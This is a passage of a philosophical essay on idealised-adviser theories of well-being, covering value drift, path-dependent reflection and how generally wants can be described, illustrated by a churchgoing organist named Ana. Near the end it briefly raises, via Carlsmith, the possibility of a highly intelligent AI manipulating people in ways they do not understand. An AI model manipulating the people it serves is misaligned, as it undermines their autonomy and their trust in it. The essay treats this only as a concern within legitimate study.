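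Rosati also argues that even if such an adviser could exist, the person might have no reason to listen to her. The premise is that what is good for a person must be able to move her, at least when she is calm and aware of the available information. Norlin illustrates the argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To know how this feels to the friends, her adviser needs empathy. But if the woman has none, the wishes of an empathetic adviser may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. The woman may protest, in Rosati's words as quoted by Shemmer, that the fully informed person is "not really her".

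Shemmer notes that Rosati is unsure how much this protest proves. She does not think the idealised self must be the same person in the ordinary sense. It may be enough that the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a wider view. But she worries that full information would change the person so much that it might also give them traits that should disqualify them as an adviser.

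Sarch (2010) disputes the premise, arguing that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. If he is right, the woman's indifference is not evidence about what is good for her. But this defence is awkward for subjectivists, many of whom adopted their view because they want a person's good to be something she could care about.

Beaulieu's (1997) master's thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts without giving up that connection. Rosati had objected that such accounts identify a person with her present motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are themselves part of her motivational system, which seems correct. If Ana is impatient with the choir and wishes she were not, her adviser can take both the impatience and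 the wish into account.

Beaulieu also argues that the changes full information causes are beneficial, so they do not undermine the adviser's authority. But on a full-information account, a change is beneficial if the informed self would favour it, and whether to trust the informed self is the question in dispute. He could appeal to the person's present ideals instead. Ana's ideals might support the change if she aims to face every truth, but they would oppose it if she aims to be faithful, and devout people often have both aims.

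### Lives that cannot be remembered together

Sobel's 1994 argument also concerns an adviser who has to compare very different lives, but it depends on memory. As crazy88 and the co-author present it, the argument's premises are that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

Suppose that stage 3 Ana lives all her possible lives one after another. By the time she reaches the life of an organist who has never seriously doubted, she remembers dozens of lives without God. She can do what the organist does, but she cannot find out what it is like never to have doubted.

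She might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then experience the organist's life as the organist does. But she must judge afterwards, when she remembers every life at once, and recalling untroubled faith alongside all the other lives may be very unlike having it. Sobel adds that the procedure might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone enough like Ana to speak for her would go mad.

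Even if she copes, her outlook would keep changing as she went on living, so her informed self at one moment might disagree with her informed self at the next. Choosing one moment as authoritative looks arbitrary. Crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, in which versions of the person extrapolated from different times and along different paths vote and trade with one another. The members don't need amnesia, but none of them can compare her own life with all the others. The two authors offer the parliament only as a way of finding out what a person values, and concede that it may fail as a definition.

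Gwern would reject the demand that the adviser never make a mistake, because no moral system could meet it. This reply suits someone who uses the adviser to find things out, but it is harder for a subjectivist who uses her to define what is good. An adviser's judgement of a life can be approximately right only if some judgement of it would be exactly right, and Sobel argues that for some sets of lives there is no fully accurate standpoint to approximate.

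A better reply is that the ranking can be rough and incomplete. Gwern describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell in which the adviser compares lives two at a time, with a points system for ties and cycles, and Campbell accepts that the results will be rough. A commenter on Gwern's post adds that a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head. Many real choices are also between lives that one person can sample. Ana could work in the city office for a month and come back still able to enjoy the organ. Sobel's argument has much less force against such comparisons than against one between untroubled faith and its absence.

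Yudkowsky doubts that living a life is always the best way to judge it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think it a wonderful idea, but he does not want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He would prefer the extrapolation to model how his current values judge possible future experiences. This removes the need to have lived every life, but it also gives today's Ana much more say, because a believer's values would be judging an unbeliever's life.

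Sobel defended idealisation in 2009 on the ground that it gives a person an accurate view of her options. His earlier argument concerned what a person loses by gaining that view. Murphy quotes him as saying that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana may treasure an afternoon at her sister's farm partly because she has few such afternoons and has never experienced life in a hundred other families.

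### The same facts shown in different ways

J. David Velleman's objection to Brandt, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), arises even when the choice is between two ordinary lives. Brandt's test exposes a person's desires to vivid representations of the facts. Velleman points out that the same facts can be represented in different ways, which can affect her desires differently. Unless one representation is the right one, there may be no single answer to what she would want if she had the facts vividly in mind.

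Suppose Ana's congregation has shrunk from sixty people to twelve in thirty years. Someone could show her this as a falling line on a graph, or as thirty photographs of the same people growing older and fewer. Both are accurate, but the graph might convince her that the post has no future, while the photographs might make her want to stay with those who are left. If she sees both, she still has to look at them in some order and dwell on one more than the other, which might also affect what she wants. Railton's change of question does not remove this problem, since his adviser also needs "complete and vivid knowledge".

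Perhaps the right representation is the one that comes naturally to Ana. Noggle says that people have to organise information somehow, that how they do so affects their thought and motivation, and that their character and commitments determine how they do it. So a theorist could fix the representation by keeping Ana's character as it is. But Ana's faith is one of the things that shape how she sees the photographs, and she loses it at stage 3. Keeping her character fixed would also bring back the difficulty Rosati raised, because an Ana with today's character cannot fully appreciate a life that calls for a different one.

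### Her own wants or her informed wants

In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to the ideas that a person's good must have some connection with her own motivations and that her motivations improve as she becomes better informed. Loeb gives three examples of such improvement. A thirsty man no longer wants a drink when he learns that it is poison. A man who wants to see someone hanged loses the desire when he learns that he has mistaken the defence attorney for the accused. A philosopher who would like to become a lifeguard grows less keen when he hears that lifeguards earn less than philosophers.

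These ideas fit together in Loeb's examples because the information serves something the person wanted all along. The thirsty man wants to live, and the philosopher presumably wants a decent income. But the ideas can conflict when information changes what someone wants for its own sake. If Ana's wants have authority because they are hers, her present wants have a better claim than those of her stage 3 self. Her stage 3 self's wants have the better claim if authority comes from being informed, but then it is no longer clear why it should matter that they are hers. A subjectivist needs both ideas, and anything more the adviser learns may strengthen one claim while weakening the other. Even someone with a good answer to Enoch's question of why we should idealise at all would still have to say how much ownership to give up for better information.

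Noggle thinks philosophers underestimate this conflict because they model desire on belief. When forming beliefs, we can safely discard whatever is peculiar to one person's point of view, since what is true for one person is true for everyone. But what benefits one person may not benefit another, so a theory that discards everything peculiar to a person is no longer about that person's well-being.

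Gwern reports that Loeb also has practical doubts. Loeb thinks it would take lifetimes to learn enough, and that limiting the adviser to the science of the day would make a person's good depend implausibly on when she lived. Gwern answers that a sufficiently powerful mind wouldn't face these human difficulties, and that physics allows psychologies other than the human one. That may show that a fully informed adviser could exist, but the more the adviser has to depart from human psychology, the harder it is to see why her wants should count as Ana's.

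### Another person, another character, or no authority

Critics who say that the informed self is not really the person may mean that she is a different individual, as Ana's sister is; that she is the same individual with a different character; or that her wants have no authority over what is good for the actual person. These claims are easy to confuse, but none follows automatically from another.

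Noggle separates numerical identity from character. He can imagine events that would turn him, the same physical being, into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. On many theories he would still exist, but he would have lost what he calls his "integrity", meaning the values and commitments that make him who he is psychologically. He says he would find it extremely distressing to learn that such a change lay ahead. The news would surely be so distressing partly because he would be the neo-Nazi.

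Authority is a separate matter from identity and character. Lonnie should listen to a pharmacist, even though she is someone else. The shy man who would love to be a comedian might trust a bolder version of himself more than he trusts himself now. Ana's character is unchanged, but she is a poor judge of the office job while she believes the rumour about her post. The pharmacist, though, has authority only because she knows something. On a subjectivist theory, the idealised self's wants must help to make things good for the person, and it is hard to see how a stranger's wants could do that. So numerical identity may matter more for defining a person's good than for discovering it.

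It is hard to argue that Ana at stage 3 is numerically a different person. People often lose their faith without ceasing to exist. She would still be her sister's sister, and if she had promised to play at Easter, she would still have made that promise. It is more plausible that she is a different person if she has to live through thousands of lives and remember them all, so that the valley is a tiny part of her past. Even then, it would take a controversial theory of identity to show that Ana no longer existed.

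The fully informed Ana does have a different character, at least in part. She has lost the conviction she had organised her life around, and today's Ana could not identify with her on a Sunday morning. But she may love her sister and care about playing well just as she did before.

The fully informed Ana's authority therefore seems to vary with the subject. Today's Ana has no reason to distrust her about the bus or the farm. If the informed Ana advises her to give up church, today's Ana has reason to listen if the informed Ana lost her faith because she found a mistake in it that she can explain. She has much less reason if the other lives merely weakened that faith until it was gone. Shemmer discusses the reverse case, in which an idealised self converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require her to accept. He thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual person to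 follow.

The informed, unbelieving Ana might not advise today's Ana to give up church. Railton asks what she would want if she were in today's Ana's position, with today's Ana's faith, and an unbeliever can think that a believer should go on playing, just as Lonnie-Plus can recommend a drink that he doesn't need. But a second unbelieving Ana, with the same information, might think that nobody should build her life on a mistake, and might want today's Ana to leave the church even if leaving made her miserable. The two advisers would disagree about how much a happy error is worth, even though they agreed about every fact of Ana's life. Today's Ana may have no view on that, since she does not think she is in error.

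## Reflection that drifts or divides

The two unbelieving Anas start out as the same woman, learn the same facts and give opposite advice. If that can happen, full information may not produce a single idealised self for Ana to consult. It may also take her far from her original preferences, even if she approves of every change as she makes it.

### Armstrong's seven steps

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, explains why he distrusts coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should act on whatever humankind's extrapolated wants agree on. Armstrong's complaint does not depend on having to agree with other people. He sees no reason to trust even his own extrapolated wants, because they might develop like this:

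1. Armstrong 1 would like to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should count for more than animals, and extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 notices that nobody has a clear definition of sentience, and extends his concern to every living thing.
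5. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life unclear too, because of viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks that anything might be beautiful to the right observer, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is in turmoil because animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to wipe out all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

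Armstrong claims only that this could happen. He doesn't give the last self's values credit for growing out of his own, because torture could probably make him accept any values, and those would have grown out of his own too. An imagined objector says this path is different because Armstrong wanted to follow it. Armstrong replies that now he knows where it leads, he must change it. He isn't sure whether that means being less altruistic, leaving his own motives alone or learning less, and he would be sorry to accept any of these. But if his initial values conflict badly with the later ones, he wants the initial ones to take priority.

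Several readers found mistakes in the chain. For example, an unclear boundary between sentient and non-sentient creatures does not make all living things equally sentient. Another reader thought "more altruism" too vague a goal to preserve anyone's values. Armstrong answered that anyone who disliked his example should substitute their own.

Ana could drift without making any obvious mistake. Suppose she wishes she were more open to people who worship differently. Once she is, she visits other churches, comes to love what they share with hers, and wishes she cared less about the differences. Once she does care less, she finds much the same reverence in people with no religion and wants to be closer to them too. A few changes later, she regards the Sunday service as a pleasant local custom and would happily let someone else play. Each Ana approves of the next, but today's Ana would be dismayed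 by the last. Approval is like trust in this respect, since a person can trust a friend without trusting everyone that friend trusts.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky imagines showing the seven steps to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. Another commenter imagines asking the AI to make him clever enough to answer, and the AI replies by asking which general rule determines whether an upgrade is safe. Anyone who judges the steps separately has to forbid one that looks harmless. The alternative is to compare the first self with the last, as Armstrong does, and let the first reject the last.

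Lukas Gloor objects that a person's opinion of where his reflection would end up does not count until he has gone through all the arguments. Gloor gives the example of a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses rights to black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man would reject where the reasoning leads only because he has a false picture of the world.

This seems right, but the first self's approval of the first step is uninformed too. When Ana wishes to be more open, she does not know that she will stop caring about the organ. An idealiser who thinks that ignorance undermines her horror at the last Ana should admit that it also undermines her approval of the next one. To correct both kinds of ignorance, we could tell her where the chain ends and take her through the arguments. But she may have changed by the time she has heard them all, and then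 today's Ana would not be the one giving the verdict.

### Small losses that compound

Armstrong gives no numbers, but a simple invented model shows how approval at every step can permit almost any change in the end. Suppose a person keeps 95% of her current concerns at each step. After *n* steps she keeps 0.95ⁿ of her original concerns, which is about 60% after ten steps, 49% after fourteen and 4.6% after sixty. She might still approve each step, because she loses only a twentieth of what she cares about at the time and knows more afterwards.

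The model assumes that someone could weigh a person's concerns and express what survives as a percentage. It also assumes that every step removes the same share of the remaining original concerns, and that lost concerns never return. If the losses instead halve each time, so that Ana loses 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%, she keeps about 90% of her original concerns however many steps she takes. If a third of her original concerns are never at risk, perhaps because nothing she could learn would make her stop loving her sister, she always keeps at least a third of them.

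The model also counts every change as a loss. If Ana stops resenting the priest because she learns that he never insulted her, she has one concern fewer, but nobody would say she had become less herself. The model also leaves out the concerns she gains. At step sixty she has a full set, even if hardly any are the ones she began with. So the 4.6% figure does not show that reflection would destroy anyone's values. That depends on whether the changes get smaller as reflection goes on and whether they mainly correct mistakes, and we can't learn either from a person's approval at each step.

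### Growing up

A commenter, Vratko_Polak, replied to Armstrong with an analogy about children who foresee that they will grow up to care more about work and less about play. They don't want those values, so they call this "the problem of growing up" and look for a safe solution. Adults would find this funny. At eight, Ana might have been appalled to hear that she would one day prefer an evening of choir practice to a birthday party, yet nobody thinks that the adult Ana has betrayed the child or that someone should have stopped her from changing.

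The analogy shows that an earlier self's horror at a later self is not enough to condemn the later one. If it were, the way nearly everyone alive has changed would count as a disaster. The analogy also suggests that a person can lose most of her early wants and still have a life that is plainly hers.

The comparison with growing up does less to show that further change would be harmless. The people who judge that growing up went well are adults with adult values, and Armstrong 7 would presumably be just as satisfied with his own development. Another commenter pointed out that many adult concerns serve childish ones, since people worry about bills and jobs partly so they can keep enjoying themselves. A child will also have to look after herself one day, so becoming an adult has usually been her only good option, whereas Ana can get by well without becoming the last Ana in the chain. Armstrong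 treated even ordinary growing up as open to question. He answered that he and his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute did discuss whether it would be right, if it were possible, to allow "superbabies" with adult intelligence and children's preferences.

### The same experiences in another order

Reflection is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order in which facts, arguments and experiences arrive. Another commenter on Armstrong's post observes that no human brain can hold all knowledge, so someone has to choose what a person learns and when. That person might come to care more or less about other people depending on whether she hears a hundred heartwarming stories or a hundred stories of cruelty. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives the everyday example of a man who meets Suzy, a medical graduate who loves the Stoics and is keen on cryptocurrency. He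 moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and falls in with libertarians. If he had met someone else that year, he might have come to value quite different things.

These differences can remain even after a person has learned everything, because the order in which she learned it can affect her final preferences. Suppose Ana's attachment to her church starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the parish nurses her through an illness, her attachment moves half of the remaining way to 100. When she learns of a scandal among the clergy, it moves half of the way to 0. If the illness comes first, her attachment rises to 75 and then falls to 37.5. If the scandal comes first, it falls to 25 and then rises to 62.5.

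The order matters because the effect of each experience depends on what Ana is like when she has it. If the illness had added twenty points and the scandal had taken twenty away, the order would have made no difference. If she relived the two experiences in turn, she would end up swinging between about 33 and 67 for ever. Real attachments do not follow such a tidy rule, but many experiences probably affect people differently depending on what came before. If so, two Anas could have the same experiences in different orders and still disagree about the church, or one Ana might never reach a settled view.

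Carlsmith thinks that followers of Hume should have expected such conflicts to remain even with full information, because they hold that a person cannot work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. If Ana cannot tell from what she knows now whether loyalty matters more than truth, she will not be able to tell from knowing everything else either. She will still have to weigh the two, and she could do so in many ways.

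### Choosing the procedure

If different procedures produce different selves, we need to know which procedure is right. Carlsmith explains why this is hard using Clippy, an imaginary robot that wants only to maximise paperclips. If Clippy's programmers had written this goal into a particular slot in its machinery, they could make Clippy vastly more intelligent and then check the slot to confirm that it still wanted paperclips. People have no such slot; their beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together. And on the view Carlsmith is examining, a person's values just are whatever the idealisation produces. So nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it preserved a person's values.

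He imagines an altruist who learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. One could say that it brainwashes people or that it shows them a more compelling way to live, and the altruist would say the second if he read it. Full information seems to require that his idealised self has read the novel, but he may reasonably not want to be judged by the egoist he would become.

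The more fully we describe a procedure, the more of these choices we have to make. Philosophers often want the idealised self to be calm, free of bias and vividly imaginative. Carlsmith asks why a person's good should depend on what she wants when she is calm rather than passionate, and what could count as a bias in her values if there is no independent truth about them.

A natural answer is to let Ana decide. She has meta-preferences, meaning preferences about her own preferences and how to revise them, and a procedure she favours would at least have some connection with her. Rosati's appeal to conditions that a person finds authoritative is an answer of this kind. Carlsmith raises three difficulties with using a person's actual meta-preferences this way.

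Ana's meta-preferences may be incomplete or may conflict. She has probably never considered whether she should read the scandalous memoir before or after the devotional one, and if someone makes her choose, her answer may depend on something irrelevant, such as the weather. She may also think both that she should settle serious questions by prayer and that she should hear the other side. To resolve that conflict, we would have to idealise her meta-preferences, but she has not decided how to do that. Carlsmith compares this with telling a group that disagrees about the best voting system to vote on it using the best voting system.

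Ana's meta-preferences may not deserve priority even when they are clear. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes that she did not want this. Most people would side with the wish. But both are her desires, and it is not obvious why one should take priority because it is about the other. We may side with the wish because it is kinder. Suppose instead that Ana takes great pleasure in playing, but a severe upbringing has left her wishing that she didn't. It would be odd to insist that the wish represents the real Ana and that she should give up the pleasure.

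Finally, Ana may be wrong about which procedure to trust. If she learned that her favourite procedure would end her love of music, she could sensibly take this as a reason to doubt it. A theory that simply accepts her present choice of procedure rules this out, because that choice becomes the standard for all her other attitudes and nothing can correct it.

To address this last difficulty by using the procedure she would choose if she were idealised, we would first have to idealise her by some procedure. If we required only that the resulting self approve of the procedure that produced it, Carlsmith thinks the test would be far too easy to pass. Someone who brainwashed him into maximising paperclips could also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

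Checking each step does not seem to help either. Suppose that something is valuable for Carlsmith if ten copies of him would want it after a thousand years of thought, provided that another ten copies had spent a thousand years approving each step. He wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checking. In practice, one could stop when the checks seemed good enough. But a definition of what is valuable for him needs a definite procedure, and for any procedure he describes, he can think of one that would catch more mistakes.

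### How far her selves might agree

None of this proves that one person's idealised selves would disagree much. Carlsmith allows that the order in which a person reads, learns and reflects may hardly matter, provided she avoids obvious missteps.

The best argument for this hope may be that full information includes information about path dependence. The Ana who ended at 37.5 can learn that she would have ended at 62.5 if the scandal had come before her illness. She might then stop treating her disappointment as a discovery about the church and discount the part of it that came from the order of events. The other Ana could make the same kind of adjustment. If they could meet, each could also help the other appreciate what she had encountered too late to take seriously. This would probably shrink many of the differences due to order. But how much each Ana discounts will depend on her outlook,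 and a devout Ana may think the timing of her illness was providence.

Her selves would not have to agree about everything to be useful. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could, so doing such things would be a mistake for him whichever plausible self he consulted. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly suggests counting only what a person would want under almost any reasonable extrapolation. This requires much less than agreement between different people. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter found such agreement surprisingly hard to produce in a model where every individual reached a stable set of views.

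For Ana, living near her sister might pass this test, and perhaps playing music well would too. Staying in the church, the question on which she most needs advice, might not pass, because her possible selves are likely to disagree about matters that already divide her, even though they would probably agree about bricks.

Someone with few settled convictions can reasonably assume that her reflections would converge. She gains by following them if they would, and has nothing to lose if they wouldn't, because then no outcome is better than any other. But Ana is already sure that she wants a religious life, and if she defers to whichever self a procedure happens to produce, she may give that life up for no reason.

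Even if every route led to the same self, we would want to know why. Armstrong suggests looking at how many end points a process has. If many different starting values lead to only a few results, the process probably shaped the outcome more than those values did. Agreement among Ana's selves would then be poor evidence that they represent her.

### Deciding what to value

Carlsmith groups his worries about idealisation into circularity, indeterminacy and "passivity". The regress of procedures falls under circularity, and the variety of possible selves under indeterminacy. Someone is passive when she treats her idealised self much as a realist treats moral facts, as an existing authority whose verdict she only has to discover.

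This attitude breaks down if Ana ever reaches ideal conditions. Suppose that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has it. To work out what she should do, she has to know what she would do. But she would do whatever she should, so her reasoning is circular. Learning more won't help, because only her own choice can settle the question. Carlsmith notes that a theory based on desires may avoid this problem, since desires often arise without anyone choosing them.

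To illustrate his alternative to passivity, he imagines a ghostly version of himself that can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and replay history with changes. It has endless patience but is not much cleverer than he is, and he trusts it a great deal. He then lets the ghost copy itself, bring in people from the past and future, create new creatures, and experiment on its own mind while other ghosts watch for accidents. The ghosts eventually form a civilisation, and he asks it to report what it values.

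If he treats this report as the definition of what is valuable for him, all the earlier problems return. Slightly different ghosts might found civilisations with very different values, and he can always imagine a better civilisation to consult. But he could instead treat the ghosts as advisers. He would readily defer to the early ones and trust the later ones less as they became harder to understand. In the end he would have to decide whether they had gone wrong, because there might be no fact left for him to discover.

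Carlsmith concludes that a person has to create some of her values by choosing. What she would want under various conditions is useful to know, but it does not bind her. A friend of his was upset that the friend's idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could simply refuse to accept that self's authority.

This is a sensible way to use an idealised self, but it gives up part of what the definitions were for. Sidgwick wanted to allow that a man could be wrong about his own good, and if Ana's choice helps to make something good for her, it is unclear how that choice could be a mistake. Carlsmith accepts that such choices are in a sense infallible. He says he has no worked-out account of how they could avoid being arbitrary, though he is moderately optimistic that there is one. Path dependence also remains, because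 Ana has to decide on a particular day, after whatever has already happened to her. Drift is still possible too. If Ana chooses to become more open this year, and next year's Ana chooses to become more open still, the chain continues even though each has decided for herself.

### Extending a concept in one's own way

Carlsmith returns to these questions in a later essay about building AIs that do what he calls "human-like philosophy". Philosophers often take a concept that people apply confidently in familiar cases and ask how it applies in strange ones. They propose a general principle, test it against intuitions about cases, and revise one or the other until the two fit, a state known as reflective equilibrium. Advanced AIs will constantly have to extend human concepts to new situations in a similar way.

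Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values may disagree about this, but so may people who begin with the same values and extend them differently. There may be no uniquely correct extension. We might still care a great deal that an AI extends our concepts in the way that is "ours", even if we could not describe that way. Teaching an AI ethics would then be less like teaching it mathematics and more like bringing it up in a culture. He leaves open whether ethics has objective answers, and he accepts that different humans may have different methods.

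He also thinks it is easy to exaggerate how precisely an AI would have to match us. Someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive, because whatever makes the case unclear probably also makes it less important. He is more concerned about manipulation. A highly intelligent AI could influence people in ways they do not understand, so they would have to rely on its sense of what counts as manipulating them. If that sense differed slightly from theirs, it could do lasting harm.

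This suggests that a person's way of revising her wants may be as much her own as the wants are. That would explain why two equally well-informed procedures need not have an equal claim on Ana if one of them follows her way of reasoning. But Carlsmith notes that it is often hard to tell whether people start with different concepts or extend the same concepts differently. Suppose the church roof collapses and the congregation moves to a school hall with an electric keyboard. If Ana refuses to play there, she may always have wanted to play in that church building, or she may have wanted to play for those services and be extending that want more strictly than her sister would.

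## How generally a person's wants can be described

Suppose Ana wants to play the organ in a particular church. We could say more generally that she wants to make sacred music, or more generally still that she wants a rewarding activity. Each description leaves out more detail than the one before, so more things fit it, from only that organ at first to even gardening by the last. Whether the keyboard in the school hall would give Ana what she wants therefore depends on how generally we describe her want.

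Everyday reports of what people want already leave things out. Suppose Fiona wants to catch a fish. A poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants a fish that she can eat and that is big enough for a meal. Some philosophers conclude that a report of a desire can be true without specifying everything that would satisfy it. Others hold that a desire is satisfied whenever its content comes true, and they can treat the report about Fiona as loosely stating a more specific desire. On either view, the minnow would not give her what she wanted. Similarly, Ana does want a rewarding activity, but it doesn't follow that any rewarding activity would satisfy her.

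### From dishes to tasty food

General descriptions are attractive partly because people who disagree about details often agree about generalities. Thane Ruthenis bases a model on this in *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, a LessWrong post that asks whether any future could be good by most people's standards. He imagines someone who loves pizza and hates seafood so much that its existence offends them, and someone else with the opposite tastes. No world would be perfect for both. But if everyone could eat what they liked and never encountered the food they hated, both would be happy enough, unless hating a certain food dominated their personality. Ruthenis concludes that although they disagree about pizza and seafood, they both want tasty food.

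The model starts from the fact that people think about the world at different levels of detail. We can describe a society person by person, by its social groups, or as one country among others. Each higher level has fewer variables, and each of its states corresponds to many states of the level below. For example, "I'm happy" is true of a vast number of arrangements of the atoms in a person's body.

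To move a person's values up a level, Ruthenis takes an average. The value of a general state is the expected value of the specific states it covers:

*U*(general state) = the sum, over the specific states it covers, of (probability of the specific state, given the general one) × *U*(specific state)

Suppose Ana gives playing the church organ a value of 10 and playing the keyboard a value of 4. If a post as a musician in the valley is equally likely to involve either instrument, its value to her is 7. If nine in ten such posts involve the keyboard, the value falls to 4.6, although her feelings about both instruments are unchanged. So the value of a general want depends on how people usually come to satisfy it. A helper who sees that "music in the valley" is worth 7 to Ana could be misled into finding her whichever post is easiest to arrange, when the figure of 7 was based on an even chance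 of the organ.

Different wants merge as they are described more generally. Liking pizza and seafood becomes liking tasty food, and liking Bob and Alice becomes liking people. Ruthenis thinks that at the most general level a person might plausibly value only one thing, such as eudaimonia, the Greek philosophers' word for a flourishing life. He also hypothesises that most people's preferences converge at some very general level, perhaps on human flourishing or empowerment.

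He presents this only as a hypothesis, though he thinks a counting argument slightly supports it. The argument is that higher levels have fewer variables with fewer possible states, so some preferences that conflict at lower levels must become the same preference at higher ones.

People's agreement tells us little about their values when their wants are described so generally that they have almost no room to disagree. There are 720 ways to rank six options from best to worst without ties. If we sort the options into two groups and ask only which group is better, there are just two possible answers. At least half of any population that answers must then agree, however much its members disagree about the six options. Armstrong made a related point about processes of reflection that have very few end points.

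Ruthenis also limits how general a description can be. Simplifying a person's values is meant to save effort, so the simplified values should lead to the same actions she would have chosen from her original values, given enough time to think. "I like people" is a fair summary of liking Bob and Alice only while it leads to the same conduct. If Bob and a stranger both need a lift to hospital and the car has room for only one of them, the driver can't use the summary to choose between them, although she knows she wants to take Bob.

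Ruthenis's main doubt about the model concerns meta-preferences. People care how their values are translated and combined, and they don't always choose the translation that preserves most of what they want. Someone deciding whose life to save may refuse to take money into account. Another person may think it wrong to let a petty liking for pizza influence the future of humanity. And someone who wants to be good but would enjoy the thrill of stealing usually tries to get rid of the thrill entirely, rather than keep it for harmless thefts. Ruthenis worries that the only way to work out a person's preferences may therefore be to simulate their mind, and that the result would depend on what they encountered and in what order. He still thinks people mostly use something like his procedure.

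Ana could have a meta-preference about how generally her wants are described. She might object to having her playing listed with tennis under "rewarding activities", because she considers playing a form of worship, and worship loses its point when she does it for the reward. The general description would still be true, since she does find playing rewarding. But if she rejects it as a basis for deciding what to give her, a procedure that uses it anyway overrules one of her preferences, even though it changes nothing in her mind.

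### The two diners

A commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that people act in the world, where the options are always specific. Almost everyone would agree to make a bad world good, but two people who disagree completely about which situations are good will still disagree about what to do.

Suppose two diners share a kitchen that can make only one dish. They rate the possible dishes out of 10, and we treat the ratings as amounts that can be averaged.

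| Dish | Diner 1 | Diner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 10 | 0 |
| Bread | 6 | 6 |
| Fish | 0 | 10 |

A cook who knows only that two diners want tasty food can't tell whether to serve them bread or toss a coin between pizza and fish. Suppose one diner rates pizza 10 and fish 0, and the other does the reverse. The toss gives each of them an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 5. They would both prefer bread if they rated it 6, but would prefer the toss if they rated bread 4. They want tasty food just as much in either case, so the cook needs to know how they rate particular dishes.

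One of Ruthenis's two replies was that good abstractions are features of the world, and people don't simply invent them to suit their values. Given a long list of particles and their movements, someone with a suitable method could discover that they form two bodies orbiting each other, whatever anyone cared about. The natural abstractions hypothesis is that this holds very widely. "Good" and "bad" are not objective states of this kind, so Ruthenis does not think the commenter's example counts against him.

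This may be right about bodies in orbit, but even perfectly objective categories would not determine which general description fits a want. Ana's playing is music, and it is also worship, a skilled use of the hands and feet, a service to the parish and a village custom. If we generalise her want to "making music", playing in a jazz band might satisfy it, whereas if we generalise it to "serving the parish", arranging the flowers might.

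Ruthenis's other reply was a small model. A system has six possible states, *a* to *f*. The first three belong to a general state *x* and the others to a general state *y*. One agent ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, and the other ranks them in reverse, but both think any of these three is far better than *d*, *e* or *f*. So both prefer *x* to *y*. They could compromise on *b*, but he argues they don't need to, because both would be happy enough with any state in *x*, even one picked at random.

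Suppose the first agent rates *a*, *b* and *c* at 10, 9 and 8, the second rates them at 8, 9 and 10, and both rate everything in *y* at 0. A random choice from *x* gives each agent 9 on average and never less than 8, so the general want captures almost everything that matters to them. But a random choice among the three dishes gives each diner about 5.3 on average, which is worse than bread, and a one-in-three chance of a dish worth nothing to him.

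Ruthenis's reply therefore succeeds when the person cares much more about whether a general want is satisfied than about how it is satisfied. This is often true. A stranded hiker who wants to be rescued will not care much about the colour of the helicopter. But to know that it is true in a particular case, we have to look at how the person rates the specific options, which the general description was supposed to make unnecessary.

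The commenter pressed the point by making one of the agents a flatworm. State *a* is then the human's ideal world, *c* is the flatworm's, and *b* is the current world. The human would not be "happy enough" in a flatworm's utopia merely because some other worlds are worse for both. Ruthenis answered that the human would at least be happy by comparison with those worlds, and that the model leaves out finer options, such as preserving a cubic mile around the flatworm and giving the human the rest of the universe. That solution is sensible, but he found it by adding detail. His original example of the pizza-lover and the seafood-lover also depends on detail. They were happy enough because each could eat separately, and if they had to share one pot, their common interest in tasty food would not help them.

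Each diner wants food that is tasty to *him*. The commenter describes "food people find tasty" as an abstraction about the two diners' values, which neither diner need value himself. Diner 1 could be indifferent to whether diner 2 enjoys his meal. So the diners may not share a want even at the general level, which matters for any attempt to compare people by their shared preferences.

### Where a want is to be found

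A sceptical writer on LessWrong argues that looking more closely at a person cannot settle how generally to describe their wants, because there is nothing so definite to find. If so, examining Ana's want would not show whether it was for this organ or for music. On this view, no actual brain is divided into the parts that philosophers tend to picture in a mind: statements that are beliefs, statements that are preferences, and methods of reasoning that operate on both. Suppose a moth steers by keeping the moon at a constant angle and ends up circling a lamp. Its behaviour fits three descriptions: it believes the lamp is the moon, it likes to keep lights at that angle, or it has a motor programme and neither believes nor prefers anything.

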